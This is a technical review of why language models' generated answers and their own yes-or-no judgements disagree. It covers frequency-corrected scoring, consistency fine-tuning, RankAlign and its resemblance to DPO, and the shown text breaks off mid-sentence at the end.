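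Validators accepted fewer correct solutions as problems became harder, but their ability to reject wrong ones showed no clear trend with difficulty. Their written reasoning suggests they accepted fewer because they often solve the problem themselves and compare the results, so they reject a correct solution when their own is wrong. On hard problems, 39.1% of the wrongful rejections contained such a mistake.

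Wrong solutions were harder to detect when they came from a stronger generator. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those written by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradict themselves within a solution, which makes the error easier to detect. A strong model is more likely to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it. Zhou and colleagues report that this pattern also holds for reasoning models, which write long chains of reasoning before they answer.

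Models that are better at solving problems are generally better at checking solutions. Checking accuracy rose steadily with solving ability on problems of medium difficulty. But it levelled off at about 65% on hard mathematics problems, compared with 50% for guessing, and was below chance on hard logical reasoning problems.

These patterns limit what a validator can add to a generator. On a set of fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B was 10.3 percentage points less accurate than Gemma2-27B. When Zhou and colleagues kept only the solutions that GPT-4o accepted, the difference between the two models shrank to 2.5 points, because GPT-4o rejected more of the smaller model's wrong solutions. The strongest generators gained little from the same filter. *UQ* found that the difference between validating and generating skill widens as models become more capable. The two findings can both hold,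 because Zhou and colleagues used stronger generators but kept the validator the same.

When used to filter solutions, GPT-4o was not much more useful as a validator than the far smaller Qwen2.5-7B on the hardest problems or on solutions from strong generators. Neither model raised accuracy by more than about 10 percentage points in these cases.

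## Why does a model disagree with its own answers?

ChatGPT's rejection of 7+8=15 and Gemma-2-2B's low score for "mammal" after "A poodle is a kind of" probably have different causes. ChatGPT had answered 15 when asked for the sum, so something about the true-or-false prompt must have caused the error. The low score for "mammal" may only mean that few people finish the sentence that way. Researchers have proposed four explanations for such disagreements: yes-or-no questions are themselves hard, post-training distorts the validator's confidence, models have knowledge that sampling rarely produces, and generators give low scores to rare answers even when they are correct. All four could be true, though each fits some cases much better than others.

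### Being asked is a task of its own

To judge a candidate answer, a model must know the subject, but it must also interpret the question, connect it to what it has learned, and reply in the right form. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, call these extra requirements task demands, a term from developmental psychology. A young child may fail a reasoning test because she misunderstood the question or forgot part of it, and Hu and Frank argue that small language models fail for similar reasons.

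In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) had already compared the probabilities models assign to text with their answers to questions about it. In the experiment closest to a generator-validator comparison, they measured the probabilities of "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", and counted the model as right if the grammatical sentence was more probable. They then asked about each sentence separately, "Is the following sentence a good sentence of English?", and compared the probabilities of Yes and No. The six models came from Google's Flan-T5 family and OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series, all now several generations old.

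In this experiment and three others, measuring the probabilities directly nearly always gave the best results. But the yes-or-no question was a stricter test, because it required a Yes for the good sentence and a No for the bad one, while the direct method only required the good sentence to have the higher probability. A model that leans towards Yes would fail on the bad sentences even if it always gave Yes a higher probability for the good ones. When Hu and Levy put both sentences in one prompt and asked which was better, accuracy rose for every model that performed above chance.

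A leaning towards Yes can't explain all of the disagreement, however. Hu and Levy also correlated how much more probable the good sentence was than the bad one with how much more probable Yes was after the good sentence than after the bad one. A constant leaning towards Yes cancels out of the second difference. The correlations were still far from perfect, and they weakened as the task or the wording of the prompt moved further from plain next-word prediction. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Hu and Mahowald, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion.

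Hu and Frank tested whether task demands affect weaker models more, using 13 open models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters, none of them fine-tuned. For LAMBADA, they measured the probability of the correct last word directly after the passage, then measured it again after a prompt with the question "What word is most likely to come next in the following text?" followed by the passage. The model already computes the answer to this question when it predicts the next word, so a model that handled the question perfectly would give the word the same probability both times. Adding the question generally lowered the probability, and lowered it more in smaller models.

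They also followed one model, OLMo 7B, through ten stages of training. Its direct predictions stopped improving early, while its answers to the question kept getting better. The model seems to have learned to predict the word well before it learned to report its prediction.

The demands of the validator prompt might also explain why Gemma-2-2B had its lowest correlation between generator and validator on LAMBADA. But Hu and Frank did not test yes-or-no questions, and in the other half of their experiments the generator faced the greater demands. These experiments compared writing an answer with choosing between fixed options, where the model's choice was whichever option it gave the higher probability. In one problem, a chair and a coat cost $13 in total, the chair costs $10 more than the coat, and the model has to give the price of the coat. The correct answer is $1.50, and the tempting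 one is $3. A model can give $1.50 slightly more probability than $3 while giving far more to some irrelevant answer, so it chooses correctly between the two but fails when it has to write the answer. The small models did roughly this, while the larger ones gave the tempting answer much more probability than the correct one.

Task demands are hard to use as an explanation of the generator-validator gap. Hu and Frank, who acknowledge that their notion of a demand is informal, count demands as low when a test resembles the model's training or narrows the possible answers. A yes-or-no question narrows the answers to two, but it resembles next-word prediction less than an unfinished sentence does. The two criteria conflict here, so the theory does not predict whether the generator or the validator should do worse.

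The task-demands explanation predicts that the gap should shrink as models grow. The evidence is mixed, since GPT-4 was on average no more consistent than GPT-3.5 in 2023 tests by Li and colleagues. Still, task demands are the most natural explanation for contradictions about simple facts such as 7+8=15, where the knowledge is clearly present and the answer is not rare.

### Calibration after post-training

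In *RankAlign*, Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the generator's probabilities may be better calibrated than the validator's. A model is calibrated if, for example, statements it gives a 70% probability are true 70% of the time.

The researchers got this idea from finding that teaching the validator to follow the generator's ranking raised the correlation more than teaching the generator to follow the validator's. Their explanation is that base models, which have only learned to predict text, are often well calibrated (Kadavath et al., 2022). Asking a model to complete "A poodle is a kind of" uses it much like a base model, while judging an answer depends more on post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and suit human preferences. Post-training may also make calibration worse (Zhu et al., 2023).

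They offer this only as a hypothesis, and some of their own results don't fit it well. Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B both have a gap, but they are base models, so post-training can't have damaged their validators. If post-training were the main cause, instruction tuning should also have lowered Llama-3.2-3B's correlations, but it had no consistent effect on them.

Poor calibration also does not necessarily change how a validator ranks answers. Doubling all of a well-calibrated validator's log-odds would make it overconfident, but would not change its ranking of candidates or its correlation with the generator. Post-training could widen the gap only if it distorted the validator's confidence more for some candidates than for others.

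A well-calibrated generator and a well-calibrated validator can still disagree. A generator is calibrated if words appear as often as it predicts, so it can correctly give a right answer a probability of 1% if people nearly always use a different right answer.

### Knowledge that sampling misses

A model can also give a very low probability to generating an answer that it can identify as correct. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben-David and colleagues, 2025) finds that models consistently encode more factual knowledge internally than they express in their outputs, though the gap varies in size. In the most extreme case, a model's internal knowledge of an answer was perfect by the paper's measure, but the model was very unlikely to produce that answer even once in repeated sampling.

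Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers and kept the ones the validator rated highly. This kind of filtering limits how much a validator can help a generator, because it cannot recover an answer that is not in the sample. A simple agreement rate also misses such answers.

Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*, looked for hidden knowledge in OLMo 2, a family of models whose developers published the full training corpus. They counted how often each named entity appears in the corpus, then tested the models with four-option questions about very frequent entities and about entities that appear only once. They also trained a small classifier, or probe, to predict from the model's internal activations whether a statement is true, and had it choose among the same four options. These are the percentages of correct choices:

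| OLMo 2 model | Frequent entities, model's answers | Frequent entities, probe | Entities seen once, model's answers | Entities seen once, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 86.5 | 90.8 | 53.6 | 75.7 |
| 13B | 87.7 | 91.3 | 60.9 | 77.5 |
| 32B | 92.2 | 93.0 | 68.2 | 79.4 |

For entities seen once, the probe beat the smallest model's own answers by 22 percentage points and the largest model's by 11. (Ye and colleagues emphasise a bigger contrast, 84% against 54%, but the 84% is the average probability that a different probe gave to correct answers. It is not a success rate.)

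Only some of the probe's lead is evidence of hidden knowledge. The probe was scored on its top choice, while each model was scored on the average of eleven answers, ten of them sampled at random, which makes a model look less accurate when it is unsure. The probe may also have learned what wrong options tend to look like. The 7B OLMo 2 model could not have stored facts about events after its training data ended, yet on one set of questions about such events the probe scored 52.9%, while the model's own answers scored 32.9%. On a second set of such questions, the probe had almost no advantage, so it is hard to know how much of its lead to discount.

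Adding examples to the prompt helped the smallest model in a way that supports both the hidden-knowledge and task-demand explanations. When Ye and colleagues added five solved questions, the 7B model's accuracy on entities seen once rose from 53.6% to 63.3%. The examples could show the model how to answer but not teach it the facts. On events after the training data ended, adding solved questions raised its accuracy by only 2 to 4 points. The 32B model gained nothing on entities seen once, perhaps because it already understood the format.

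A probe reads the model's activations without asking the model for a verdict, so it is not a validator. When Ye and colleagues asked for one, the results were much worse. On questions drawn from academic papers in the training data, the 7B model answered correctly 75.5% of the time, but its verdicts on its own answers were right only 28% of the time. Even if every correct verdict was an acceptance, the model accepted at most 37% of its correct answers (28 divided by 75.5) and rejected the rest. Ye and colleagues call this overconfidence, but it looks more like underconfidence. The small model could not use whatever its activations contain to judge whether its answers were correct.

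The 32B model's verdicts on its own answers were right 83.8% of the time on the academic questions, but accepting every answer would have been right 83% of the time. On events after its training data ended, its verdicts were right about 54% of the time, slightly less often than if it had rejected every answer (about 56%). Ye and colleagues conclude that self-assessment works on content seen in training and collapses on unseen content. However, most of the apparent collapse may come from the model giving fewer correct answers, and they acknowledge that they did not account for the balance between right and wrong answers.

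### Rare answers

Hidden knowledge is easiest to establish when a question has one correct answer. If there are several, a model may rarely give one of them simply because it usually gives another, in which case the knowledge isn't hidden. Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) work out how the generator and validator scores should differ for an ideal agent that never contradicts itself.

Suppose the agent is unsure which answers to a question are correct. It considers various complete lists of correct answers and gives each list v a probability p(v). Its validator's probability for an answer y is the total probability of the lists that include y:

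p_V(y) = Σ p(v), over all lists v that include y

When someone asks for a correct answer, the agent chooses one from the list it believes. Let π(y | v) be the probability that it chooses y if it believes list v. This is zero if y is not on the list, because the agent never offers an answer it believes to be wrong. The generator's probability for y is then

p_G(y) = Σ p(v) × π(y | v), over all lists v that include y

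Dividing p_G(y) by p_V(y) gives a weighted average of π(y | v) over the lists that include y. Call this average a(y). It is how often the agent says y when y is correct, so

p_G(y) = p_V(y) × a(y)

A low generator score can therefore mean that the agent doubts the answer, or only that it prefers to give other correct answers.

To separate the two, Rodriguez and colleagues consider what happens when someone asks the same agent for an incorrect answer. It now chooses only answers that it believes to be wrong. Let p_G'(y) be the probability that it says y in reply, and let b(y) be how often it says y when y is wrong. By the same reasoning,

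p_G'(y) = (1 − p_V(y)) × b(y)

Dividing one equation by the other and rearranging gives the paper's main theorem, which holds whenever p_V(y) is strictly between 0 and 1:

p_V(y) / (1 − p_V(y)) = [ p_G(y) / p_G'(y) ] × r(y), where r(y) = b(y) / a(y)

The left side is the validator's odds. If the agent favours common answers as much when looking for a wrong answer as when looking for a right one, a(y) and b(y) are equal and r(y) is 1. The answer's popularity then cancels out, and the validator's odds equal p_G(y) / p_G'(y).

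Suppose, for example, that an agent is asked to name a noble gas and chooses among helium, oganesson and nitrogen. It is 90% sure that helium and oganesson are the noble gases, in which case it would say helium 95% of the time and oganesson 5% of the time. It gives the remaining 10% to the possibility that only nitrogen is one. In that case, if asked for a wrong answer, it would offer helium and oganesson with the same frequencies.

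| | Helium | Oganesson | Nitrogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability when asked for a correct answer, p_G | 0.855 | 0.045 | 0.1 |
| Probability when asked for an incorrect answer, p_G' | 0.095 | 0.005 | 0.9 |
| p_G / p_G' | 9 | 9 | 1/9 |
| Validator's probability, p_V | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Validator's odds | 9 | 9 | 1/9 |

The generator ranks nitrogen above oganesson, although the agent is 90% sure that oganesson is correct and nitrogen is wrong. Dividing by p_G' removes this error and gives exactly the validator's odds. The agent is perfectly consistent, yet its generator's log-probabilities and its validator's log-odds have a correlation of only about 0.26 over the three answers. A low correlation in a real model is therefore weak evidence of self-contradiction when a question has several correct answers.

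The theorem is exact, but using it requires an assumption about r. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that r should be close to 1 if an answer's frequency does not depend on whether it is correct, but they admit that this is hard to check because r is intractable to estimate even in simple cases. The assumption would fail if, for example, the agent picked helium and oganesson equally often when asked for a wrong answer, instead of in their usual proportions. Then p_G' would be 0.05 for both, and p_G / p_G' would be 17.1 for helium and 0.9 for oganesson, although the validator's odds are still 9 for each. Oganesson would still rank above nitrogen, but anyone relying on the corrected score would wrongly conclude that the agent doubted it.

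Ranking answers to one question only requires r to be about the same for every candidate, even if it isn't near 1. Most questions have far more wrong answers than right ones, so a given answer will usually come up less often among the wrong answers than it would among the right ones, and r will be well below 1. If r is equally low for every candidate, its logarithm adds the same constant to every score, which changes neither the order nor the correlation.

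Another difficulty is that language models are not agents of this kind. They may not answer both prompts from a single set of beliefs, and they can give an answer that they would judge to be wrong. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore treat the theorem as a standard that a consistent model should meet, not a description of how existing models work.

### Two ways to correct the score

Taking logarithms and leaving out r gives a frequency-corrected generator score:

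corrected score = log p_G(y) − log p_G'(y)

Rodriguez and colleagues estimate the second term in two ways. In one, the negative-prompt correction, they prompt the model for an incorrect answer and measure the probability it then assigns to the candidate. This follows the theorem closely, but it relies on the model interpreting an unusual request correctly. Post-training mostly teaches models to give correct answers, so small models in particular may not respond as the ideal agent would.

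The unconditional correction takes less computation. It subtracts the log-probability of the candidate answer without the question. The score then measures how much the question raises the answer's probability, which is known as pointwise mutual information. Holtzman and colleagues used a similar correction for multiple-choice questions in 2021, but did not derive it from a theory of consistency.

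Rodriguez and colleagues present this second correction as a rough substitute for p_G', but the first half of their proof can also justify it. Since p_G(y) = p_V(y) × a(y), dividing p_G(y) by a(y) would give the validator's probability. Dividing by the unconditional probability instead works if it is roughly proportional to a(y), meaning that answers that are common in general are also common among correct answers. If nitrogen is as common in ordinary text as helium and oganesson together, and those two appear in a ratio of 95 to 5, the correction gives helium and oganesson equal scores and nitrogen a score one-ninth as high, as it should.

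Subtracting p_G' adds a second measurement of the model's beliefs, because p_G' depends on what the model believes to be wrong, and any improvement could come partly from this extra measurement. An answer's unconditional probability is the same for every question, so correcting for it can only remove the effects of how common or how long the answer is.

### How much of the gap is a scoring artefact

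Rodriguez and colleagues applied both corrections to models they had not trained further. The table gives the generator's AUROC and its correlation with the validator, both multiplied by 100. They used Gemma-2-9b-it for the instructions and categories tasks and the larger Gemma-4-31b-it for the coding task. In the categories task, the model has to give an example, as in "An example of a fruit is a".

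| Generator score | Instructions, AUROC | Instructions, correlation | Coding, AUROC | Coding, correlation | Categories, AUROC | Categories, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 57.5 | 16.3 | 65.7 | 34.1 | 66.9 | 31.5 |
| Unconditional correction | 81.0 | 44.0 | 72.9 | 22.4 | 77.7 | 50.0 |
| Negative-prompt correction | 64.5 | 25.3 | 71.1 | 38.5 | 81.2 | 48.0 |

On the instruction-following task from IFEval, the unconditional correction raised the correlation from 16.3 to 44.0. This closed about a third of the distance to a perfect correlation of 100 without changing the model. The generator also became much better at ranking correct responses above incorrect ones. Because the unconditional correction uses no information about the prompt, this part of the gap seems to come from how the generator's score depends on the text of the answer.

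On the request for an email with at least ten placeholders, the unconditional correction raised the correlation from −0.24 to 0.64 and the generator's AUROC from 43.1% to 85.3%. The validator's scores did not change.

The size of the improvement over the whole task is less certain. Elsewhere in the paper, the same untrained model has a corrected correlation of 35.5 on IFEval instead of 44.0, perhaps because that comparison covers only the 20 prompts held out for testing. Both figures are well above 16.3.

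On categories, both corrections raised the correlation by more than 16 points, to about 50. This fits the theory well, because every category has many correct examples and some are much more familiar than others.

The results differ for coding, where the unconditional correction lowered the correlation from 34.1 to 22.4, although Rodriguez and colleagues write that both corrections improved AUROC and correlation on every task. The negative-prompt correction raised the correlation by only 4.4 points, about what chance could produce given standard errors of 2 to 3 points. The corrected scores had higher AUROC, meaning they separated correct programs from incorrect ones better, but AUROC ignores the order within each group. The unconditional correction may have made that order agree less with the validator's.

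Even the gain in AUROC on coding is hard to interpret. To include solutions that were correct but unlikely, Rodriguez and colleagues changed the variable names in all the correct programs to capital letters. Programmers seldom write Python this way, so the change makes the text of the correct programs less probable. Correcting for rarity then partly undoes a disadvantage that the researchers introduced.

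## How is a model trained to agree with itself?

The measured gap can shrink if we correct the generator's score for how common an answer is, but this correction doesn't change the model. Researchers have also tried to close the gap by training the model further. Consistency fine-tuning, from 2023, trains a model on examples where its generator and validator already agree. RankAlign, from 2025, trains the validator to rank answers in the same order as the generator.

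### Consistency fine-tuning

Li and colleagues begin with the same procedure they use to measure the agreement rate. The model writes answers, offering some as correct and others as incorrect, and then judges them. If it offers 80167 as the correct answer to 89541 − 9374 and its validator replies True, the researchers keep both the answer and the verdict. If the validator replies False, they drop both. They then fine-tune the model to raise the average of this sum over the examples they kept:

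log p(answer | generator prompt) + log p(verdict | validator prompt)

Nobody needs to know the right answers at any point.

The process can run for several rounds. The fine-tuned model writes and judges a new batch of answers, and more of them pass the filter because the model now agrees with itself more often. Li and colleagues then train the original model, rather than the fine-tuned one, on the new batch. They train Alpaca-30B with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights fixed.

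The table gives averages over the six tasks, in per cent. The generator's score combines accuracy on the two arithmetic tasks, exact matches on trivia, and GPT-4's ratings on the other three tasks.

| | Agreement | Generator's score | Validator's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-30B before training | 65.1 | 63.9 | 79.9 |
| Trained on unfiltered answers | 63.4 | 64.2 | 81.1 |
| Consistency fine-tuning, round 1 | 85.9 | 76.4 | 87.2 |
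| Round 2 | 93.0 | 77.5 | 88.3 |
| Round 3 | 94.1 | 73.9 | 88.4 |

Alpaca-30B starts at 65.1%, higher than its 59.9% in the comparison with OpenAI's models, mainly because Li and colleagues now let it reason step by step on the arithmetic tasks. In their abstract, they report a rise from 60% to 93%, so about five points of that rise come from better prompts rather than training.

Training on everything the model wrote, without the filter, did not make it more consistent, so the improvement depends on the filter. Filtering can work even when the generator and validator agree no more often than chance. On harmful questions, one round of training raised Alpaca-30B's agreement rate from 51.6% to 79.7%.

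Suppose a validator guesses True or False at random for each of 100 answers, half of which the generator offered as correct. About 50 verdicts will happen to match what the generator intended, and the filter keeps only those. In this set, every answer offered as correct is marked True and every answer offered as incorrect is marked False, so the validator learns from the same verdicts it would have seen if it had been told the generator's intention. Without the filter, about half the verdicts would be wrong and the validator would learn nothing from them.

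The filter would not help a validator that always outputs True. The researchers would keep only the answers the generator offered as correct, all with the verdict True, so the validator would learn to keep outputting True.

### Effects on accuracy

Agreement rose on every task, but accuracy rose much less evenly. The next table compares Alpaca-30B before training and after three rounds, in per cent.

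| Task | Agreement before | Agreement after | Generator before | Generator after | Validator before | Validator after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 75.9 | 93.9 | 89.2 | 88.4 | 75.4 | 85.3 |
| Trivia | 79.9 | 96.4 | 66.3 | 67.5 | 65.4 | 69.6 |
| Arithmetic | 62.9 | 96.5 | 66.8 | 72.7 | 74.3 | 82.9 |
| Persona | 49.0 | 98.0 | 41.8 | 83.7 | 81.7 | 99.6 |
| Planning arithmetic | 71.2 | 97.0 | 44.1 | 47.5 | 97.0 | 96.3 |
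| Harmful questions | 51.6 | 82.8 | 75.4 | 83.7 | 85.7 | 96.7 |

Li and colleagues explain the gains by treating agreement as a filter for good training data. If the generator and validator make different mistakes, an answer they agree on is more likely to be right. Suppose a generator is right 60% of the time, and its validator accepts 80% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. Of 100 answers, the validator accepts 48 right ones and 8 wrong ones, so 86% of the accepted answers are right. But if the validator makes the same mistakes as the generator and also accepts 80% of the wrong answers, it accepts 48 right ones and 32 wrong ones, so 60% of the accepted answers are right, the same as before filtering.

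On trivia, the filter seems to have selected only slightly better data. Li and colleagues report that exact-match scores were 10% higher when the generator and validator agreed than when they disagreed. If that means ten percentage points, the examples that passed the filter would have scored about 68%, compared with 66% for all examples, because the generator and validator already agreed on four fifths of the questions. This small difference may explain why the generator barely improved. It scored slightly lower than the model trained on unfiltered answers, which reached 68.4%.

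When one role is much stronger than the other, Li and colleagues expect only the weaker role to improve, because the answers that pass the filter mostly reflect the stronger role's judgement. The persona task roughly fits this. The validator could usually identify the persona behind a text, but the generator often failed to write in character. The generator's score doubled after training.

Trivia questions also show that agreement can rise without much gain in accuracy. After three rounds of training, the model agreed with itself on 96.4% of the questions, but only 67.5% of its answers were exact matches. Training also removed most of the disagreement that a developer could have used as a warning of wrong answers. Before training, the validator disagreed with the generator on 20.1% of the questions, enough to flag up to 60% of the wrong answers. Afterwards it disagreed on 3.6%, enough to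 flag at most 11%. These shares count every answer that isn't an exact match as wrong, but some are correct and just worded differently, so the true shares could differ.

The results on planning arithmetic are stranger. The generator's score rose from 44.1% to 63.1% in the first round, stayed near that level in the second, and fell to 47.5% in the third. Li and colleagues write that later rounds maintain the first round's gains, but here the third round lost most of them. With an accurate validator, a generator that finds a correct change 47.5% of the time should also have an agreement rate of only about 74%, not 97%.

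One possible explanation is a loophole in the validator prompt. The generator is allowed to change only one number in the equation, but the validator's prompt includes only the new equation. If the generator changes two numbers, it can write a true equation that the validator accepts even though the answer is wrong. Such answers would pass the filter, and further rounds would reinforce them. Another possibility is that Li and colleagues measured the validator's accuracy on equations other than the model's own, and that the validator had come to accept too many of the model's own.

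Alpaca-7B, a smaller model, gained less when Li and colleagues applied the method to it on two tasks. Agreement rose from 58.1% to 71.2% on harmful questions and from 60.7% to 82.2% on style, but the generator's score on style fell slightly, from 61.2% to 59.8%. On harmful questions, the validator's accuracy rose from 82.4% to 85.1%, less than the 89.9% it reached with unfiltered training. They suspect that a weak model's answers are still poor after filtering. That may be true of style, where the validator started at 63%, but it is less convincing for harmful questions, because the small model's validator started only about three points behind the large one's.

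### What a yes-or-no filter discards

In the first round, the filter removes about a third of Alpaca-30B's examples, all of them cases where the model contradicts itself. The model therefore trains only on examples it already handles consistently, and has to generalise from these to the cases the method is meant to fix.

Li and colleagues also tried training on all the examples, including those where the generator and validator disagreed. They put a label in front of each example to mark whether the two had agreed, then used the label for agreement whenever they queried the model. This raised average agreement to only 69.1%, compared with 85.9% after one round of filtering.

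The filter also doesn't account for how confident the model is. An example that the validator rates True with 51% probability may get the same verdict as one it rates True with 99%, and both then count equally in training. Li and colleagues suggested that future work replace the binary verdict with a probability, so that training could make the generator's and validator's confidence agree. Because all the examples come from the model's own output, the method also provides no training on answers the model would rarely write.

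Rodriguez and colleagues used a modified version of consistency fine-tuning as a baseline for RankAlign. Their candidates come from datasets, so there is no record of whether the model offered each one as correct. They instead compare each candidate's generator and validator log-odds with the dataset averages, and keep the candidate if both are above average or both are below. An answer to which the validator gives a 90% probability of Yes can therefore count as a rejection if the validator's average is higher still. They also seem to have run only one round. The weak correlations they report for consistency fine-tuning are therefore only indirect evidence about the original method.

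### Training on pairs

RankAlign uses graded scores instead of verdicts. It aims for a high correlation between the generator's and validator's log-odds. Correlation is measured over a whole set of answers, and Rodriguez and colleagues point out that it is hard to say what log-odds the validator should give any one answer. They therefore train on pairs of answers, where they can check whether the validator ranks the two in the same order as the generator.

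The procedure has four steps:

1. Compute the generator's log-probability for every prompt and candidate answer in the training set.
2. Draw pairs at random, and keep a pair only if the two log-probabilities differ by at least a margin δ, which is usually 2.5.
3. Put each answer of the pair into its own validator prompt, and compute the log-probability of Yes after each prompt.
4. Adjust the model's weights to reduce the loss below.

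loss = −log σ( β [ log p(Yes | preferred) − log p(Yes | other) ] )

"Preferred" is the validator prompt with the answer that the generator scored higher, and "other" is the prompt with the answer it scored lower. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant β controls how strongly the loss responds to a difference between the two log-probabilities.

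The two answers usually belong to different questions. Suppose the generator gives "insect" a much higher probability after "A bee is a kind of" than it gives "mammal" after "A poodle is a kind of". RankAlign would then train the validator to be more confident that a bee is an insect than that a poodle is a mammal.

Pairing examples greatly increases the amount of training data available. The 3,000 training examples on categories form about 4.5 million pairs, of which Rodriguez and colleagues used roughly 3,500 to train Gemma-2-2B. They used only 779 pairs on LAMBADA. Gemma gives most of the right words there a high probability, so perhaps few of the pairs they drew differed enough in probability.

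### What each pair changes

Write d for the difference log p(Yes | preferred) − log p(Yes | other). The derivative of the loss with respect to d is

−β σ(−βd) = −β / (1 + e^(βd))

Each training step pushes log p(Yes | preferred) up and log p(Yes | other) down by the same weight. With β = 1, this weight is close to 1 when the validator ranks the answers wrongly by a wide margin, 0.5 when it scores them equally, and close to 0 when it ranks them correctly by a wide margin. Training therefore concentrates on pairs where the generator and validator disagree, which consistency fine-tuning discards.

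The loss does not depend on how far apart the generator's scores are. Two answers with generator log-probabilities of −1 and −4 produce the same loss as two with −1 and −12. But many pairs together carry information about distance. Suppose the generator scores five answers, each at least 2.5 below the one before, and the validator gives all five the same score. If training uses every pair, the top answer is preferred in four pairs and the bottom answer in none. The net pushes on the validator's scores, from top to bottom, are then evenly spaced at 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2. This may be why a loss that uses only order can produce a high Pearson correlation, which measures how well the scores fit a straight line.

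The margin prevents training on differences that mean little. A gap of 2.5 in natural logarithms means the generator gives one answer about 12 times the probability of the other. Much smaller differences could easily reverse if the prompt were worded slightly differently, but without the margin, the loss would still push the validator's scores apart as though the order were certain. When Rodriguez and colleagues set δ to zero in preliminary experiments with Gemma-2-2B, both correlations and accuracy fell. They also tried a margin of 5 on categories, but 2.5 worked best.

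Only the generator determines which answer is preferred. The candidates come from labelled datasets, but the ranking doesn't use their correctness labels. If the generator scores a wrong answer above a right one, RankAlign trains the validator to do the same.

Training should therefore correct the validator's error about the olives, because Gemma-2-2B's generator was right about them. But the generator gave "mammal" a low score, so "mammal" would be the lower-scoring answer in most pairs. Training would then make the validator less confident that a poodle is a mammal, even though it was originally right.

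Pairs from different questions add to this problem. An unfamiliar but correct example of a noble gas might have a generator log-probability of −6, while a wrong answer to a question with only one plausible kind of reply might have −3. The difference exceeds the margin, so RankAlign would train the validator to score the wrong answer higher. FLORA, a 2026 method by Rodriguez and colleagues, pairs only answers to the same prompt and discards pairs whose order contradicts a known label.

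Rodriguez and colleagues say that the right direction for training may depend on what the model is used for and on whether its generator or its validator is more accurate. RankAlign trains the validator to follow the generator's order, which suits cases where the generator is more accurate. The researchers also tested the reverse, RankAlign-V2G, which trains the generator to follow the validator's order.

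### Order without a verdict

Suppose the generator gives two answers log-probabilities of −1 and −4. These differ by 3, more than the margin. The validator ranks the answers in the wrong order, with log p(Yes) of −0.9 for the answer the generator prefers and −0.2 for the other. The difference is −0.7, so with β = 1 the loss is log(1 + e^0.7), or 1.10.

Here is that starting point with two possible results of training:

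| | log p(Yes), preferred | log p(Yes), other | p(Yes), preferred | p(Yes), other | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −0.9 | −0.2 | 0.41 | 0.82 | 1.10 |
| Scores move apart | −0.3 | −1.5 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Both scores fall | −3.3 | −4.5 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.26 |

If the scores move apart, the validator accepts the preferred answer and rejects the other. If both scores fall, it rejects both. The loss is 0.26 in both cases because the log-probabilities differ by 1.2 in each. The loss therefore controls which answer ranks higher, but not whether the validator accepts either one.

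The scores drift down more often than up because a log-probability can't go above zero, which limits how far training can raise them. Suppose five answers are all correct, and training brings the loss on each neighbouring pair down to 0.26. Each log p(Yes) must then be 1.2 lower than the one before. Even if the first answer has a p(Yes) of almost 1, the other four have at most 0.30, 0.09, 0.03 and 0.01. Since No takes most of the remaining probability, the validator rejects four of the five correct answers.

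The loss can fall even when the order does not improve. Suppose the validator gives Yes a probability of 0.9 for the preferred answer and 0.8 for the other, with No taking the rest. The order is already right, and the loss is 0.64. If both log-odds fall by 1, the probabilities become 0.77 and 0.60. The log-odds are as far apart as before, but the loss is now 0.57. Once most pairs are in the right order, training therefore pushes the validator towards No in general.

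This push towards rejection comes from using log p(Yes) in the loss. Rodriguez and colleagues measure consistency with log-odds, which, unlike log p(Yes), have no upper limit. A validator could accept all five correct answers and still keep them 1.2 apart, with log-odds of 5.8, 4.6, 3.4, 2.2 and 1.0. If the loss also used log-odds, lowering every score by the same amount would not change it. Using log-odds would therefore remove the push towards rejection, though it would not correct the verdicts.

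The ceiling on log p(Yes) may help explain why Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct rejected every correct answer in the TriviaQA test set after training with RankAlign. All the TriviaQA training answers were also correct, so training could rank them only by making the model less likely to accept some than others.

The loss also has no term for the generator. The generator and validator share weights, so training the validator can change the generator's answers, and on some datasets the generator became much worse.

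### The resemblance to DPO

RankAlign's loss closely resembles that of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common method for training models on human preferences. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the older method, developers first train a separate reward model to predict which responses people prefer. They then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, while keeping it close to the original model. DPO combines both steps in a single loss.

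Each DPO example consists of one prompt and two completions, one of which a person preferred. The loss is

−log σ( β [ log ( p(preferred completion) / p_ref(preferred completion) ) − log ( p(other completion) / p_ref(other completion) ) ] )

where every probability is conditional on the same prompt. The term p_ref is the probability from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model from before DPO training.

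The reference model enters through a derivation. Suppose r(x, y) is the reward for completion y to prompt x, and a developer wants high rewards but subtracts a penalty, weighted by β, for departing from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the known solution to this problem:

p(y | x) = p_ref(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

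r(x, y) = β log [ p(y | x) / p_ref(y | x) ] + β log Z(x)

DPO also assumes the Bradley-Terry model of preferences, in which a person prefers one completion to another with probability σ(difference in reward). Computing Z(x) would take a great deal of compute, but both completions have the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels out of the difference, leaving the DPO loss.

RankAlign trains a model to say Yes more readily to one question than to another. It compares the same completion, Yes, after two different prompts, whereas DPO compares two completions of the same prompt, such as two summaries of an article. Unlike DPO, RankAlign has no reference model.

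Rodriguez and colleagues explain this omission by saying that they want the generator and validator to agree in absolute terms, not relative to where the model started. To test the choice, they also trained a variant with a reference term:

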